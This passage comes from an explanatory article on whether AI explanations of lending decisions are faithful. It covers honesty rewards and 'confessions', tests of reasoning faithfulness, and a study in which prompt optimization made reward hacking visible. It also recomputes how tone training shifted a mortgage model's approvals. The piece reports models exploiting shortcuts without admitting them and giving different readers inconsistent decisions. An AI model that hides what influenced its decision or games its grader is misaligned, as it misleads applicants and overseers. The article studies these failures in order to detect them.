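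The copy's skill extended to new questions, but the hints had the same form in training and testing. In other experiments, the team trained explainers to describe patterns of activity inside a model and the effects of altering them. Training improved these explainers too, but each kind of explanation needed separate training. Nothing in the results suggests that an explainer trained on hints could report how a postcode influenced a decision.

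### A separate reward for honesty

Training gives a model little incentive to admit a shortcut if admitting it loses it the reward for the task. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, and a grader removes the point whenever the model admits the shortcut. The model then scores higher by staying silent. Suppose instead that the model writes a separate report after its answer, and an honest report earns another point without affecting the first. The model then scores 2 if it reports the shortcut and 1 if it doesn't. In 2025 OpenAI worked on separate reports of this kind, which it called confessions.

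The faulty reward in Turpin and colleagues' experiment had part of this design because it didn't penalise admissions, which may be one reason they became more common. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model were penalised for admitting a cue. That could happen at a bank whose head of credit rejects every memo that mentions a postcode. If the bank later trained the model on those rejections, it would link honesty to approval again.

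Even with separate rewards, the grader needs a way to tell whether a report is honest. If the grader judges by plausibility, the model will learn to write plausible confessions. The reward has to depend on evidence such as the postcode test, and on checks that avoid the problem with proportional audits, which penalise honest reports.

### Gains on one test and not another

Training a model to pass one test of faithfulness may not improve its results on others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* examined this with three small models. For each question, the researchers sampled several reasoning traces, scored them on a single test, and trained the model on the best ones, sometimes with the worst as examples to avoid. They then evaluated the trained models on other tests.

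Four of the tests altered the reasoning trace, as Lanham and colleagues did. Training on one of these tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Another test removed the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's parameters to see whether the answer changed. Training on that test carried over more reliably, improving scores on tests that don't change the parameters in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions.

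If a supplier tells a bank that it has trained its model to be faithful, the bank should ask which test the supplier used, and then run a different one. The study excluded planted hints because results depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint, so it doesn't show whether any of this training makes a model more likely to disclose an influence.

Developers can also improve a model's performance by changing its instructions instead of its parameters. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared the two approaches in settings where a model could earn a high score through an unintended shortcut. An automatic method called GEPA searched for instructions that raised the score. When the instructions led the model to use the shortcut often, they tended to describe it in detail. The traces of models that learned the same shortcuts through reinforcement learning mentioned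 them less consistently, and usually only in passing.

A regulator could read such instructions before the bank processed any applications. But they describe a general strategy, not what decided a particular case. They might also omit a preference for certain postcodes that the model had picked up in earlier training.

### One decision explained to different readers

A loan officer and an applicant need different explanations of the same decision. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B to write both, using American mortgage applications from 2024. Lenders had approved about 75% of these applications.

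The model reasons about an application, writes an explanation and then gives its decision. Cheng and colleagues added two sets of adjustable parameters, called adapters, to the model. They trained the first by rewarding decisions that matched the lender's, and used it for both readers. Then they froze it and trained the second on 1,000 applications to improve the tone of letters to applicants. The reward for tone depended on whether an eighth-grader could read the letter and how many polite expressions it contained, such as "thank you".

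Cheng and colleagues found that three loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations to the original model's in 24 of 30 comparisons, and members of the public preferred its letters in 418 of 536. These ratings don't measure faithfulness.

The researchers also state that training for tone did not materially change the decisions. Overall accuracy supports this, since it fell only from 84% to 82.5%. Their more detailed figures don't. *Precision* is the share of the model's approvals that the lender had also approved, and *recall* is the share of the lender's approvals that the model also approved. The share of all applications that the model approves is therefore:

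*recall × share approved by lenders / precision*

before training for tone: *0.889 × 0.75 / 0.898 = 74%*

after training for tone: *0.967 × 0.75 / 0.830 = 87%*

Accuracy hid the change because the additional approvals included both good and bad ones. Of the applications that lenders had refused, the model refused about 70% before this training and only about 41% after it. The version for loan officers, which doesn't use the adapter for tone, still approves about 74%. In at least 13 of every 100 applications, the officer and the applicant would therefore receive opposite decisions. (These are the author's calculations from the published precision and recall.)

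The change may have occurred because the model writes its explanation before its decision, so a letter full of thanks and encouragement could make an approval more likely. The change also makes the public's ratings harder to interpret. By the same calculation, the original model approved only about 58% of applications when writing to applicants. Participants had to choose the letter they would prefer to receive, and if the rated letters were typical, many of those choices were between an approval and a refusal.

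Cheng and colleagues removed the applicants' race, ethnicity and sex from the data, but the sample application in their paper still includes the property's census tract and the percentage of minority residents there. These are close equivalents of the postcode, and the bank's test would work on them in the same way.

Versions of an explanation for different readers can reasonably differ in vocabulary, length, tone and technical detail. An applicant may also need advice that a loan officer doesn't. But every version should give the same decision and the same main factors, in the same order of importance, and should be consistent about whether each factor helped or hurt the application. If the letter has room for only two reasons, they should be the two most influential in the officer's memo. The instructions in this study asked for "specific, doable steps" after a refusal, which could favour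 reasons an applicant can act on, such as debts, over ones they can't easily change, such as an address.

A bank could test its own system as follows:

1. Choose a sample of applications and measure each factor's influence on the decision.
2. Generate every reader's version, and count the applications in which the decisions differ.
3. Remove greetings and titles, and give each version to a person who hasn't seen the others. That person lists the factors that the text presents as important, in order.
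4. Compare the lists with one another and with the measured influences.

Both comparisons in the last step are necessary. If the memo cites debts and income while the letter cites debts and savings, at least one of them is wrong, and the bank can see this without measuring anything. But if both leave out the same factor, the bank can find the omission only by comparing them with the measured influences.

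The bank could prevent some of these failures by having the model make its decision and write the officer's memo first. A separate stage would then rewrite the memo for the applicant, but could not change the decision or the list of factors. Making the letter friendlier could then no longer turn a refusal into an approval, though any factor missing from the memo would also be missing from the letter.
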